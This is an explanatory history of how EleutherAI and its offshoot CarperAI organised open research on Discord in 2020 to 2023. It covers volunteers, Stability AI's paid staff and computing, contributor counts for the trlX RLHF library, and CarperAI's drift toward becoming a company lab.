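# How CarperAI organised open research: Discord channels, volunteers and paid staff

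## How EleutherAI did research in public, 2020 to 2022

CarperAI was a research lab that built free software for training language models on human feedback. Louis Castricato started it in 2022 from within EleutherAI, a volunteer research community on the chat platform Discord. Like EleutherAI, CarperAI ran a public server with channels for projects and welcomed anyone who wanted to help. In October 2022 it introduced itself as the "newest lab within the EleutherAI research collective" and directed interested readers to its Discord.

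The lab studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, which leaves it fluent but poor at following instructions. Developers then give it prompts, ask people to rate or compare its answers, and usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. OpenAI had used RLHF to train InstructGPT, which outsiders could use only through the company's own interface. RLHF requires a large model, processors to run it and people to rate its answers, and few hobbyists can supply all of these alone.

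EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server whose members wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Within two years, members had released an 800-gigabyte collection of training text called the Pile, a toolkit for testing models, and a series of models. The last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was the largest English language model available to the public when it was released in February 2022. Phang and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop on research collaboration at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. All five authors belonged to EleutherAI, and one was Castricato, CarperAI's founder, so the paper is better evidence of what he thought he was copying than of how well it worked.

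### Science in the open

EleutherAI called its practice "science in the open", which referred to how it conducted research rather than how it released results. A lab can publish open-access papers and release its code and trained models for anyone to download, but still work behind closed doors until the day of release, as most do. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with developers from 14 open language model projects, describes this usual approach as "develop-then-release". Its examples include Meta's Llama models, which the company built with very little outside collaboration before publication.

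Science in the open lets outsiders read the planning, the failed runs and the arguments over implementation while the work is still going on, and join in. EleutherAI still distinguishes this from releasing models, data and code. *Building the Global Research Community* lists those releases and separately says that EleutherAI does the work where "anyone can follow along and contribute". *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) draws on three other volunteer groups to make a similar argument, that openness should also cover who can take part in building AI.

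In late 2021, EleutherAI's members left the live charts of the GPT-NeoX-20B training run on a public web page, told nobody, and waited to see who would notice. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the first person to notice was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom the other users ignored for more than a week. EleutherAI also promised the model's partially trained versions to anyone who asked, but it had not received one serious request by the time it wrote the retrospective.

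### From an idea to an announcement

EleutherAI had no formal membership. Anyone could join the server, and anyone who considered themselves a member was one. The server had a handful of general discussion channels and others for active projects. Everyone could read all of the channels except a few private ones for administration and moderation. Members coordinated almost entirely in writing, which let people on opposite sides of the world follow the same project, but they also held a few regular voice sessions, such as reading groups. Because there were so few general channels, conversation in them was crowded and sometimes chaotic. Phang and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because people came across work they would not have looked for.

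A project started with one member's idea, often a reaction to a newly published model or finding, or a question left over from earlier work. One person often did the first experiments alone. In July 2021, for example, OpenAI released a set of image-generating models. Six days later, an EleutherAI member with the username RiversHaveWings had a method for steering them with written descriptions. The method ran in a free online notebook, so other people could try it without a computing cluster.

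If the early results drew interest, the member recruited volunteers from the server. Once the group had worked out what the project would involve, it could ask for a share of EleutherAI's pooled computing resources, which came from sponsors such as the cloud company CoreWeave. Phang and colleagues do not explain who approved these requests or on what grounds. This is the least documented step in the process, though it must have mattered most to anyone who wanted to train a large model.

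A project could also get its own channel, where the detailed technical discussion then took place. Because the channel was public, it also served as an informal newsletter. Readers might help with a bug, share expertise or offer other resources. When a project with substantial EleutherAI participation was finished, its members announced it to the whole server.

This freedom to start things did not extend to EleutherAI's most used software. A developer there told Linåker and colleagues that the core team kept the final say over GPT-NeoX, its library for training models, and over its testing toolkit, because a careless change could break software that many other people relied on. Outside code contributions to GPT-NeoX were rare anyway, because few people had the expertise. The developer also described offering volunteers the lead on whole projects that staff had no time to run. Linåker and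 colleagues published these interviews in 2025, when EleutherAI had employees, and the division of labour was probably looser in 2021.

### Claimed benefits and admitted costs

Phang and colleagues claim that working in public made onboarding fast. A newcomer could read back through a channel, learn the state of the project and the group's customs, and start helping without an introduction. Researchers also shared half-tested guesses and negative results, which seldom reach a journal. Phang and colleagues attribute this openness partly to Discord's association with games and casual talk. Outside experts who were struggling with similar problems also offered suggestions. People had reason to take conversations seriously because these could soon turn into experiments.

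The evidence for all of this is the authors' own experience. They report that people with little computing background became core contributors or led projects within weeks, but they call this observation anecdotal. They do not count the newcomers who tried and gave up, or systematically compare the group with a closed lab. The developer interviewed by Linåker and colleagues, also an insider, confirms that experts regularly answered questions on the server, including some from otherwise closed companies.

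Scotti, however, warns in *How to structure open science collaborations online* that newcomers may find it impossible to work out a project's status "amidst the chatter", and that organisers risk spending time on people who later disappear. He writes from experience at MedARC, a medical AI group that another EleutherAI member founded. EleutherAI later set up a mentored summer programme, and the idea came from a conversation about the many people without research experience who were joining the server and offering to help. A readable chat history seems to have been enough for confident newcomers with some technical skill, but others needed a person to guide them.

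The authors acknowledge that some volunteers joined a project with enthusiasm and then drifted away, delivered late or did not deliver at all, so the rest of the group had to wait. They say that EleutherAI had been lucky in its motivated members and high-profile projects, and that it would need better ways to reward good work.

Scooping was also a worry, because a company or a well-funded university group could read an idea in a public channel, carry it out faster and publish it without giving credit. Members tried to protect their claims by writing blog posts and even by citing their own tweets. This did not always work, and the authors accept being scooped as a consequence of working in public.

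Finally, some discussions perhaps should not have been public. EleutherAI weighed the dangers before it released a major model, but nobody could vet every message in an open chat for research with harmful uses, so the group relied on its members' discretion. This is the most uncomfortable of the three admissions because many of those members took seriously the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe.

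### BigScience and LAION

Phang and colleagues argue that EleutherAI was, to their knowledge, the only major research lab that worked mainly in public, and they support this by comparing it with two other open groups. BigScience was a research workshop, coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face in 2021 and 2022, in which more than a thousand volunteers built the language model BLOOM. It held its discussions in an invite-only Slack workspace. LAION, a community best known for its huge collections of captioned images, had a public Discord server but made heavy use of private threads, and did much of its research on a second, private server until it was ready to show the results.

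*BigScience* (2022), by the organisers Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, confirms that participants in the project joined Hugging Face's company Slack as guests and saw the channels of their own working groups. But anyone could read the online folder of working documents by default, and participants made many technical decisions in public on GitHub. Admission was not very selective, since the organisers sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations and then issued open ones. In an undated statement, LAION describes its development as public on GitHub and Discord and open to everyone. The statement does not mention a private server. The two descriptions of LAION could both be true if they refer to different projects or months.

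Other groups also welcomed strangers or showed unfinished work. EleutherAI differed by also holding its everyday conversations in public, including the parts nobody would think to put in a document.

BigScience also differed from EleutherAI in that a company's employees helped keep the work moving. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released results from 365 of them. Most participants were unpaid, and every effort depended on their motivation and spare time. When a deadline approached and a decision or a piece of work was missing, Hugging Face often assigned its own people to it. According to Linåker and colleagues, between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without that help. EleutherAI had sponsors for its computing but no employer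 to supply staff in this way, and the lack of one began to affect its work in the spring of 2022.

### The lull of 2022

After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI went quiet. Its second retrospective calls April to July 2022 an "identity crisis" and says members sometimes wondered whether the project was over. The main cause was that leaders had left for other employers. Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of the founders, had set up Conjecture, an AI safety research company. Ben Wang and Leo Gao joined OpenAI. Stability AI, which funded much open work on image generation, hired most of the members with experience in that field. Stella Biderman, another leading member, became heavily involved in BigScience, so paid work was not the only attraction. Castricato was by then building CarperAI.

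As people left, others followed because they wanted to be where the activity was, and the server had even less to offer those who stayed. This was a particular danger for a community whose main attraction was the chance to watch and question active researchers.

Leahy concluded that you cannot really get people to do boring work without paying them. The GPT-NeoX-20B run had involved plenty of it. The team wanted to keep every saved copy of the model, but the storage was too small, so somebody had to move files by hand before it filled up. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed.

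Biderman came to the same view later that year. She thought EleutherAI was too chaotic, and that it taught people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to use those skills for free. She returned to the old method, opening a project channel for Pythia, a family of models for studying how language models learn, and persuaded two well-known members to run projects on the server. She also helped core contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time, with support from Stability AI that the retrospective calls critical. Activity recovered, but because the channels and the funding arrived together, it is hard to say how much either would have helped alone. EleutherAI itself blamed day jobs. When it announced that it would become a non-profit institute, it wrote that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour week was "unsustainable for most contributors".

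Phang and colleagues published their paper in October 2022, a few months after the lull. They mention volunteers who drift away, but not that the whole community had nearly drifted away.

### Discord as an archive

Phang and colleagues also write that almost all discussion was "publicly accessible and searchable" because members worked in text, and that newcomers could read the history for a full view of how the research had proceeded.

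In a 2024 podcast, *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Castricato described a finding that had no paper and could be found only in "a random discord message" on EleutherAI's server. He said that he and someone from EleutherAI had gone through a well-known set of human preference data from the AI company Anthropic. They found a great deal that would identify a person as American and nothing that would identify a person as South African. He blamed the prompts, which he said people in San Francisco had written without noticing how much their own surroundings influenced them. This matters for RLHF because a model trained on such data learns the preferences it contains.

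This single remark, made from memory, does not prove that such messages are lost. EleutherAI's second retrospective quotes old server messages word for word, so people who were there could evidently still find some of them. A researcher who was not there would have to know that the conversation took place, join the server and guess the words the two people used, and might still not learn how much of the data they had examined.

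## How CarperAI was set up in 2022: channels, volunteers and paid staff

In late 2021 Castricato was running his research from one channel on EleutherAI's Discord server. A year later he led CarperAI, a lab with its own Discord server, paid staff and access to Stability AI's processors. The two available accounts of how this happened differ on whether he meant to start a lab.

### Two accounts of the founding

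EleutherAI writes in its second retrospective that Castricato finished a project on preference learning in late 2021 and began to find a single Discord channel too limiting. He also noticed that nobody in open-source AI was trying to build models like InstructGPT. In mid-spring 2022 he set out to build CarperAI to fill that gap and make RLHF usable by every lab, academic or commercial.

In 2024, Castricato told Nathan Lambert, the RLHF researcher who hosts the Interconnects podcast, how CarperAI began. In 2021 he had experimented with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and found that the tools were not ready. TRL, an open library by Leandro von Werra, was buggy and abandoned. Castricato and a colleague, Alex Havrilla, copied it and added support for DeepSpeed, which spreads training across many processors. They planned to merge this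 addition back into TRL and were not thinking of starting a lab. Then they decided that engineers would only want to use the library if they rewrote it completely. They designed the rewrite, trlX, around EleutherAI's cluster, realised that other organisations could run it on theirs, and created CarperAI.

Both accounts could be mostly right. EleutherAI dates the lab to the spring, and CarperAI did not release trlX until October, but the two men may have started on their copy of TRL long before October. EleutherAI wrote its version within a year of the events, whereas Castricato was speaking from memory and was not entirely consistent. A few minutes earlier in the same interview, he said that trlX had been designed from the beginning for companies with engineering teams and perhaps a thousand processors. He was probably thinking of the rewrite rather than the first patch.

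People with a large cluster built CarperAI's main product, and it suited others with similar resources. A volunteer with one graphics card could read the code and fix parts of it, but could not test it at the scale it was meant for. Castricato recalled that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people asked him for help with models of about 400 million parameters while he was busy training one a hundred times larger.

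People also disagreed about whose lab it was. In its October 2022 announcement, CarperAI called EleutherAI its "parent org". EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*, a preface to the retrospective, lists Castricato's group among three that had left to start their own organisations. Habib, chief executive of CarperAI's partner Humanloop, called CarperAI "a subsidiary of Stability" in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, and he presumably knew whom his company was dealing with. Castricato remembers founding CarperAI shortly before it joined Stability AI. Someone who arrived from EleutherAI's server that autumn could reasonably have thought they were helping a community project, when they may also have been helping a company.

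### The server and its channels

CarperAI copied EleutherAI's basic arrangement. On its website, it invited readers interested in joining to "check out our Discord or Twitter". The invitation did not mention vacancies, required skills or an application.

CarperAI's more specific invitations were in its repositories' READMEs, the introductory files that visitors see first. One was for OpenELM, a library for evolutionary search, in which a language model produces many variants of a program or text and the software keeps the best ones to vary again. Ecosyste.ms' *openelm*, an entry in an index of open-source software, preserves the README, which asked anyone who had questions or wanted to contribute to go to the #openelm channel on CarperAI's server. The project was fairly easy to join without special equipment, because the developers wanted to support people with "many different compute profiles".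 OpenELM could run in a free online notebook or use a company's model through a paid interface.

A second channel, #code-pile, was for a project to assemble a large public collection of text about programming. Besides code, the organisers wanted questions and answers from Stack Overflow, software manuals, tutorials and discussions on GitHub and Reddit. The work suited volunteers because each source could be a separate job. According to CarperAI's *Code-Pile* (2022), a contributor first proposed a dataset by filling in a template on GitHub. They then checked whether someone else was already working on it by looking through EleutherAI's earlier repositories, asking in #code-pile and on EleutherAI's server, and consulting shared spreadsheets. After that they copied the repository, built a small working example, submitted it as a pull request (a proposed change for the maintainers to review)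 and kept extending it. CarperAI told anyone who wanted to use the collection, "It's not finished, ask on discord".

The organisers also put their plan online as *Code Pile Organization*, which takes EleutherAI's Pile as its model. Each part of the new collection was to have its own repository and a public discussion section, especially for questions of ethics. The page has a space for community resources that the organisers could debate including, and a "living budget" for recording processor hours, paid annotation and possible contractors. EleutherAI's volunteers had relied on donated computing, but CarperAI's organisers expected from the start to pay for some of the labour.

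Only these two project channels are clearly documented in public. trlX may well have had one too, but its README, in the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, refers contributors only to guidelines and documentation. No list of the server's channels, public archive of its messages or call for collaborators in particular roles seems to survive. Without these records, it is impossible to tell how many people answered the invitations or how often they got a reply. It is also unclear whether CarperAI kept EleutherAI's rule that everyone could read nearly every channel.

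### How many people worked there

The best figures come from a retrospective by EleutherAI, which writes that CarperAI had grown to 13 full-time people and over 40 volunteers "in the past 8 months". Eight months from mid-spring 2022 is around December. This fits the rest of the retrospective, which describes the release of the Pythia models on 16 December and the response during the following week, then looks ahead to 2023. EleutherAI published the full text only after the preface, so the figures were somewhat old when readers first saw them.

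EleutherAI does not say whom it counted as a volunteer, so the 40 could all have worked every week or could include people who had offered to help once. The full-time figure is easier to interpret. Leahy and Black's company, Conjecture, had 18 full-time people according to the same retrospective, so CarperAI was close in size to an ordinary start-up, with a larger group of unpaid helpers.

On Interconnects, Lambert guessed that CarperAI had "five plus full time employees" doing RLHF. This is lower than 13, but his guess left out anyone who worked full-time on something else, such as OpenELM. Lambert also said that these employees worked both in the open and for private industry, and that he would not ask about the private work because it was all under non-disclosure agreements. Castricato did not confirm or correct any of this, and went on to talk about the difficulty of scaling PPO.

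That exchange is weak evidence, since it doesn't specify the clients, the work or the hours. But Lambert had relied on Castricato for much of his early writing about RLHF, and he said this directly to Castricato. If he was right, some of the paid staff spent part of their time on work they could not discuss in a public channel, and CarperAI's volunteers saw less of what the experienced members were doing than EleutherAI's volunteers had.

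CarperAI's page on Hugging Face, a site where labs publish their models, describes the lab as a non-profit and lists 49 team members, close to EleutherAI's total. This version of the page dates from December 2024 or later, so the count may not match the team in 2022. Being listed shows only that a person had access to the account, which both staff and volunteers might have needed.

### What Stability AI supplied

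Stability AI became famous in August 2022 when it released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said in Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, a podcast interview from November 2022, that the company provided "employment and benefits and equity" for communities such as EleutherAI. He did not give CarperAI's terms separately, but he spoke of it as one of Stability AI's own labs and praised "the Carper team led by Louis" for trlX.

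Mostaque first imagined a network of communities that would reward all their members. After about a month he chose a more conventional business, selling services based on open software, but he kept one part of the earlier idea. He said that when Stability AI earned money by running an open model, it set aside 10 per cent for developers. Half was for the model's creators, even if they did not work for the company. The other half was for a pool that affiliated developers would distribute by vote, starting in a month or two. No public record shows whether any CarperAI volunteer received this money.

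The company also contributed computing power. Its cluster had started with about 4,000 A100s, then Nvidia's leading AI processors, and was growing. When the interviewer, Lukas Biewald, asked how a researcher would apply to use it, Mostaque said active members of the communities were the most likely to get time, on anything from one A100 to 500, depending on the project's quality. He said it helped to bring other community members onto the team. The company was still setting up a formal grant system. Until then, he advised people to join a community and contribute, which he called "the best interview of all".

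He was talking about processors, but the same path could lead to a job, because Stability AI also hired from these communities. A manager who has watched someone work in a public channel for months knows more about them than a CV would show. But contributors could be assessed this way for months without pay or any promise of a job, which favours people with time to spare. Some thought the experience was worth it anyway. The CARP team, who had worked on an earlier EleutherAI project, told EleutherAI that they had coordinated work at a scale that most independent researchers and PhD students could not imagine.

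Shivanshu Purohit followed this path from volunteer to employee. In a spring 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 087*), he describes joining EleutherAI as a volunteer in 2020, when the pandemic had left people at home with spare time. He became a full-time employee of Stability AI in 2022. By the time of the interview, he was EleutherAI's head of engineering and had a day job as a research engineer at Stability AI. OpenELM's citation file lists him as an author, so he also contributed to CarperAI's work. EleutherAI also chose him as one of three people to run its new non-profit institute.

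Purohit describes one project of that period on which Stability AI employees worked with part-time staff who were about to move to EleutherAI, using Stability AI's processors. Because so many posts overlapped, it is hard to separate the organisations, and a count of "volunteers" depends heavily on who paid them and for what. Purohit, for example, started as a volunteer, but CarperAI's sponsor paid his salary.

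Mostaque said researchers' contracts allowed them to release anything they made as open source "unless we specifically agree otherwise". That exception would have allowed the confidential work that Lambert mentioned. Mostaque also said the company kept its product teams apart from its researchers and did not give researchers product deadlines.

Biewald raised the obvious weakness of the arrangement, which was its dependence on one supplier. People who disagree with an open project can copy the code and continue separately, but they would still have to ask Stability AI for processors to train a large model. Mostaque agreed that the company had a lot of control over access. He said that no single organisation should have that control, and that he wanted the communities to find their own computing. He also said that images, audio and video were by far the most lucrative part of the business,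 and that he considered language models, which were CarperAI's main work, less impactful.

### The model announced in October 2022

CarperAI's most ambitious plan was to build a large instruction-following model, like InstructGPT, that anyone could download. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* reports that the partners announced the plan on the Wednesday after Stability AI revealed $101 million in new funding, which makes the date 19 October 2022.

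CarperAI divided the work among five partners. EleutherAI and Multi, a start-up using language models for business automation, would train the underlying model. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Humanloop, which specialised in adapting models to human feedback, would help collect people's judgements of the model's answers. Hugging Face would host the finished model and help build demonstrations and evaluation tools.

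Habib adds that the model would have 70 billion parameters, three and a half times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B, and that the partners would train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. He does not mention EleutherAI or Multi, and describes CarperAI as training the model itself. The accounts may contradict each other less than they seem to, since people like Purohit belonged to more than one of these groups.

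EleutherAI was the only one of the five partners that had grown out of volunteer work. Companies were to supply the processors, human feedback and hosting, and the announcement set no tasks for volunteers. Cost was one good reason for this. Purohit later told The Jim Rutt Show that 100,000 examples of the detailed data needed for this kind of training could cost $1 million to $5 million. Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, saw more of a role for enthusiasts. He told TechTarget that language models take a lot of time, so projects benefit when more people work on them out of passion, and that open release makes more testers available. He also warned that open projects need oversight and administration.

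The announcement is inconsistent about whether the model had already been trained. One of its opening points says that the model "was trained" with RLHF, but the point before it says that CarperAI "will release" the model, and a later passage says that EleutherAI and Multi will train it. The past tense is almost certainly a drafting mistake, because Habib uses the future tense throughout, and in spring 2023 Purohit still described a public model trained with RLHF as a goal for later that year.

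## Who did the work in CarperAI's open repositories, 2022 to 2023

CarperAI's Discord conversations have no known public archive, but its code is still on GitHub, which attaches a name to every commit, or recorded change. These names are the best available evidence of how widely the work was spread among contributors. Dozens of people contributed to trlX, the lab's library for RLHF, but five of them did most of the work.

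### Five developers and many single fixes

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counts 337 commits to trlX under 57 names. The most active developer seems to be listed twice, as "reciprocated" with 54 commits and as "Max" with 14. CarperAI's release notes credit reciprocated with pull requests that appear under "maxreciprocate" in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / CarperAI/trlx issues and pull requests*, so this is almost certainly one person who changed usernames. That person made 68 commits, Jonathan Tow made 51, the accounts shahbuland and Dahoas made 34 each, and cat-state made 22. Together these make up 209 commits, or 62 per cent of the total. Another 35 names have one commit each.

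Another 40 commits are in the name of Leandro von Werra, who wrote TRL, the library that CarperAI had forked. These are probably older commits that came over with TRL's code, though this is unconfirmed. Without them, the five made 209 of 297 commits, or 70 per cent. The release notes, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, list 184 pull requests from version 0.2 to version 0.7.0, and von Werra opened none of them. Yet *CarperAI/trlx* (von Werra, Tow and colleagues, 2023), the entry for version 0.5.0 in the research archive Zenodo, lists him first among 29 contributors, ahead of people who had opened dozens of pull requests. GitHub does not label trlX as a fork, according to Ecosyste.ms, but the developers could have uploaded TRL's history to a new repository. The dates of his commits would show whether they did.

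The pull requests are a check that does not depend on von Werra. The five core developers opened 124 of the 184, or 67 per cent, and 102 came from Tow and reciprocated alone. In the table, "outside" contributors are everyone except the five core developers, Castricato, and Duy Phung, another CarperAI researcher.

| trlX release | Pull requests listed | Opened by the five | First-time outside contributors |
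|---|---|---|---|
| v0.2 | 16 | 11 (69%) | 2 |
| v0.3 | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 |
| v0.4 | 39 | 25 (64%) | 7 |
| v0.5.0 | 48 | 33 (69%) | 8 |
| v0.6.0 | 25 | 19 (76%) | 4 |
| v0.7.0 | 35 | 20 (57%) | 11 |

New people kept arriving, but few stayed. Of the 35 outside contributors, 27 have a single pull request in the notes, and only two appear in more than one release. One of the two, alexandremuzio, wrote example scripts for running trlX on Stability AI's cluster, so may not have been an outsider.

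A smaller group worked on OpenELM, the library for evolutionary search. Ecosyste.ms counts 108 commits by nine people. Herbie Bradley made 39, Honglu Fan 28 and TheExGenesis 17, or 78 per cent between them. The 114 pull requests came from a larger group of 17 people.

### What the counts miss

Ecosyste.ms also gives each repository a "development distribution score", which is one minus the share of commits made by the most active committer. A score near zero means that one person made almost all the commits. trlX scores 0.84 (1 − 54/337) and OpenELM scores 0.64 (1 − 39/108). The work on trlX looks well shared by this measure, though the score doesn't show how the other commits are divided. Errors in the list of names can also change the score. Counting reciprocated and Max as one person lowers trlX's score to 0.80, and removing von Werra's commits as well lowers it to 0.77.

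The score does not show whether work was paid. A company with no volunteers would score 0.90, higher than trlX, if its ten employees each made a tenth of the commits.

Commits are also a poor measure of effort. Tow has 51 commits and 48 pull requests in the release notes, so the maintainers probably merged each pull request as a single commit. A corrected typo would then count for as much as several weeks of programming. The shahbuland account has 34 commits but only two listed pull requests, both for documentation. Most of its commits were probably made directly to the repository, so each small step would have counted separately.

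The index is incomplete too. It has only 94 pull requests for trlX, about half the number in the release notes. For OpenELM, its figures for individual authors add up to only 60 of the 114 pull requests. One of those authors, daia99, opened at least 11, second only to Bradley, but the list of committers has nobody by that name. A committer called Andrew, with one commit, may be the same person. OpenELM's developers also kept some experimental code on a separate branch, a parallel version of the repository, which the index would miss if it counted only the main branch. Someone could therefore contribute to OpenELM for months and have very few commits counted.

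### Contributors with jobs elsewhere

The Zenodo entry for trlX lists 29 people and gives an employer or university for 12 of them, but for none of the five core developers. Three people, including von Werra, were at Hugging Face. Others were at Samsung Research, Harvard, the German AI company Aleph Alpha, the language technology company Narrativa, and Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs. The affiliations look like text from people's own GitHub profiles (one reads "AI engineer at Ex-Human"), so they may have been out of date.

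Most of these people were probably volunteers, in that neither CarperAI nor Stability AI paid them, but some may have contributed as part of their jobs elsewhere. Ayush Thakur of Weights & Biases connected trlX to his company's tool for trying out many training settings, and later fixed an error involving the company's software. He is the other outside contributor who appears in more than one release. Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face has one pull request in the notes, which updated trlX's acknowledgement of TRL.

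Many first contributions were small repairs. The user mrm8488 corrected a typo in the repository's second entry, thedch improved the README, and xu-song fixed a broken setting in a notebook. Thomas Simonini of Hugging Face reviewed the documentation. Newcomers also worked on the central algorithm. For example, TobiasNorlund's first contribution fixed a bug in trlX's PPO calculations.

Outsiders also built several of the features that made trlX usable on modest hardware. Ethan Kim opened an issue asking for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. He then wrote the initial version. In CarperAI's preliminary tests, LoRA used about 30 per cent less memory and 20 per cent less time for the same performance. Another first-time contributor, aicrumb, added a more compact optimiser (the part of the program that updates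 the model), which saved 15 per cent of memory in one example.

CarperAI sometimes marked out work for newcomers. *Repository Issues*, a listing of beginner tasks, includes a trlX issue from February 2023 labelled "good first issue" and "contributions welcome". The proposal was to merge two parts of the model when someone trains with LoRA. A first-time contributor, glerzing, worked on this in version 0.7.0, and on moving trlX to a different library for LoRA and similar methods.

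People who offered changes usually got an answer, though not always soon. In Ecosyste.ms's incomplete data, trlX's maintainers took an average of 15 days to close a pull request and two months to close an issue. These averages include the core developers' own requests, so newcomers may have waited longer.

### Who got credit in the paper

*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi et al., 2023), a paper describing the library, appeared in December 2023 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Its title page lists ten authors. Six had done the work at CarperAI, three were from EleutherAI, and the tenth, Ethan Kim, was by then at a company called vectorshift.ai.

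The conference's online record, also under Havrilla and colleagues, lists only eight authors, leaving out Kim and Shivanshu Purohit. CarperAI copied the shorter list into the citation it recommends in its README, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, so anyone who uses that citation omits the only author from outside the two labs. The omission was probably a clerical error, since Castricato (2023) cites all ten in *trlX*, the abstract of a talk he gave that month.

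The paper's author list does not quite match the group of people who wrote the code. *trlX* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2023), an earlier citation for the software itself, credits seven people, including Shahbuland Matiana, whose account has 34 commits but who is not an author of the paper. Phung, the paper's third author, has only seven commits, but one of Phung's pull requests added a full example of training a model to summarise text, the task in one of the paper's two main experiments. People also earn authorship through experiments and writing, so the difference alone does not show that anyone lost credit unfairly.

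The title page is also the clearest evidence linking people who wrote the code to paid jobs. It lists Tow, Phung and Maksym Zhuravinskyi under both CarperAI and Stability AI. It does not show when Stability AI hired them, so some of their earlier commits could have been unpaid.

### Why the core stayed small

PPO, the algorithm trlX was built around, takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate a new batch of answers for every round of training. Havrilla and colleagues explain that the computer must hold three models in memory throughout: the one being trained, a reference copy for measuring how far it has drifted, and a reward model of similar size. Generating the answers can take up to ten times as long as the training step that uses them.

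Castricato told Interconnects that CarperAI typically used about 100 graphics processors (GPUs) for PPO on models of 70 billion parameters or more. At that size, PPO needed many adjustments to work at all. The team had to train the value function, which estimates how much reward an answer will earn, before it trained the language model. It also used different software for writing answers and for training, so the developers had to move the model's new parameters from one to the other after each update. Castricato did not think they ever found a very effective way to do this.

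Castricato estimated that the ordinary processors coordinating the GPUs accounted for about 80 per cent of the processing time. The team considered rewriting the connection in Rust, a faster programming language than Python. Few volunteers would have had the skills for this engineering, and even fewer would have had a cluster to practise on. Even a correct program could produce a poor model, so Castricato advised starting as many training runs as possible, perhaps 300, and stopping about 99 per cent of them early. He concluded that it made no sense for "random hackers" to work on PPO.

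The release notes support his account. For its largest models, trlX relied on NeMo, Nvidia's software for dividing a model among many GPUs. Every listed pull request that mentions NeMo came from cat-state or Tow. Outsiders worked on the parts they could test with less equipment.

Computing power does not fully explain why hardly any outside contributors came back for another release, since improving the documentation or writing a notebook did not require 100 GPUs. Many contributors had jobs or studies, and some may have needed only one fix for their own project. The core developers could spend far more time on the code if CarperAI or Stability AI was paying them. The repositories do not show which of these reasons mattered most.

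### The crowd after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made RLHF famous, and trlX was one of the few open libraries for it. Castricato recalled that its number of GitHub stars, which users add much like bookmarks, "exploded". He gave no figures, but trlX eventually had more than 4,600 stars, about 80 for every name in its list of committers.

Castricato had in mind users at companies with large clusters, and CarperAI packaged trlX to run on software those companies already used so that their engineers could install it easily. But the first newcomers after ChatGPT asked for help with small models, and he said they were mostly bloggers. He admitted that CarperAI "almost weren't positioned" to benefit from the excitement.

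The attention may have led some people to contribute. Versions 0.4 and 0.5.0 (released in February 2023) had 15 first-time outside contributors, compared with five in the previous two releases. But the core developers also did more, so their share of the pull requests fell only slightly.

Some of the repository's early entries were about helping newcomers, although Castricato described it as a library for companies. One of the first 21 entries is Castricato's request for a better notebook example for Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser. The 49th is a question about how to get started as a "domain expert", and in the 65th Simonini asks how to improve the documentation for beginners. The repository opened on 3 October 2022 and reached its 320th entry on 21 February 2023. If entries were added at an even pace, Simonini's question would fall around the start of November,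 weeks before ChatGPT's release.

CarperAI continued to make allowances for users with limited hardware. In its README, it advises people who run out of memory to process one example at a time, shorten the text and freeze the model's layers so that training doesn't change them. They can then raise the settings until the memory is full. The README also links to two Colab notebooks that use GPT-2, a small model by the standards of 2022. First-time contributors had added Colab notebooks in version 0.5.0, including one on the same subject as one of these two.

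Havrilla and colleagues describe people with a single GPU as one of trlX's three intended user groups. They report that freezing layers, LoRA and other memory-saving methods can together cut the memory needed for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, by up to 75 per cent. They write that LoRA and frozen layers make RLHF on medium-sized models possible even on one consumer graphics card. trlX also included implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed collection of rated texts, so the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In their tests, ILQL came close to PPO with a fraction of the computing.

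A single GPU was enough to use these features, but the developers tested frozen layers and LoRA on eight A100s and used 16 GPUs for ILQL with LoRA on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A volunteer could run the notebooks at home but would have needed time on someone else's cluster to repeat the paper's experiments.

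## How CarperAI became a Stability AI lab and its public projects stopped, 2023 to 2026

In October 2022, CarperAI called itself a lab within EleutherAI. In March 2023, EleutherAI counted it among the groups that had left. That July, Stability AI referred to "its CarperAI lab" in *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023). CarperAI's developers made their last change to trlX within the next six months.

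### Three descriptions of one lab

Under each description, different people would have set the priorities. Members of a lab within EleutherAI would propose projects to the community and ask for a share of its processors. A group that had left EleutherAI could choose its own projects, and a company's lab would normally answer to the company's managers.

CarperAI may not have moved steadily from a community to a company. Habib already called it "a Stability AI company" in October 2022, and the public wording may have changed more than the arrangement did.

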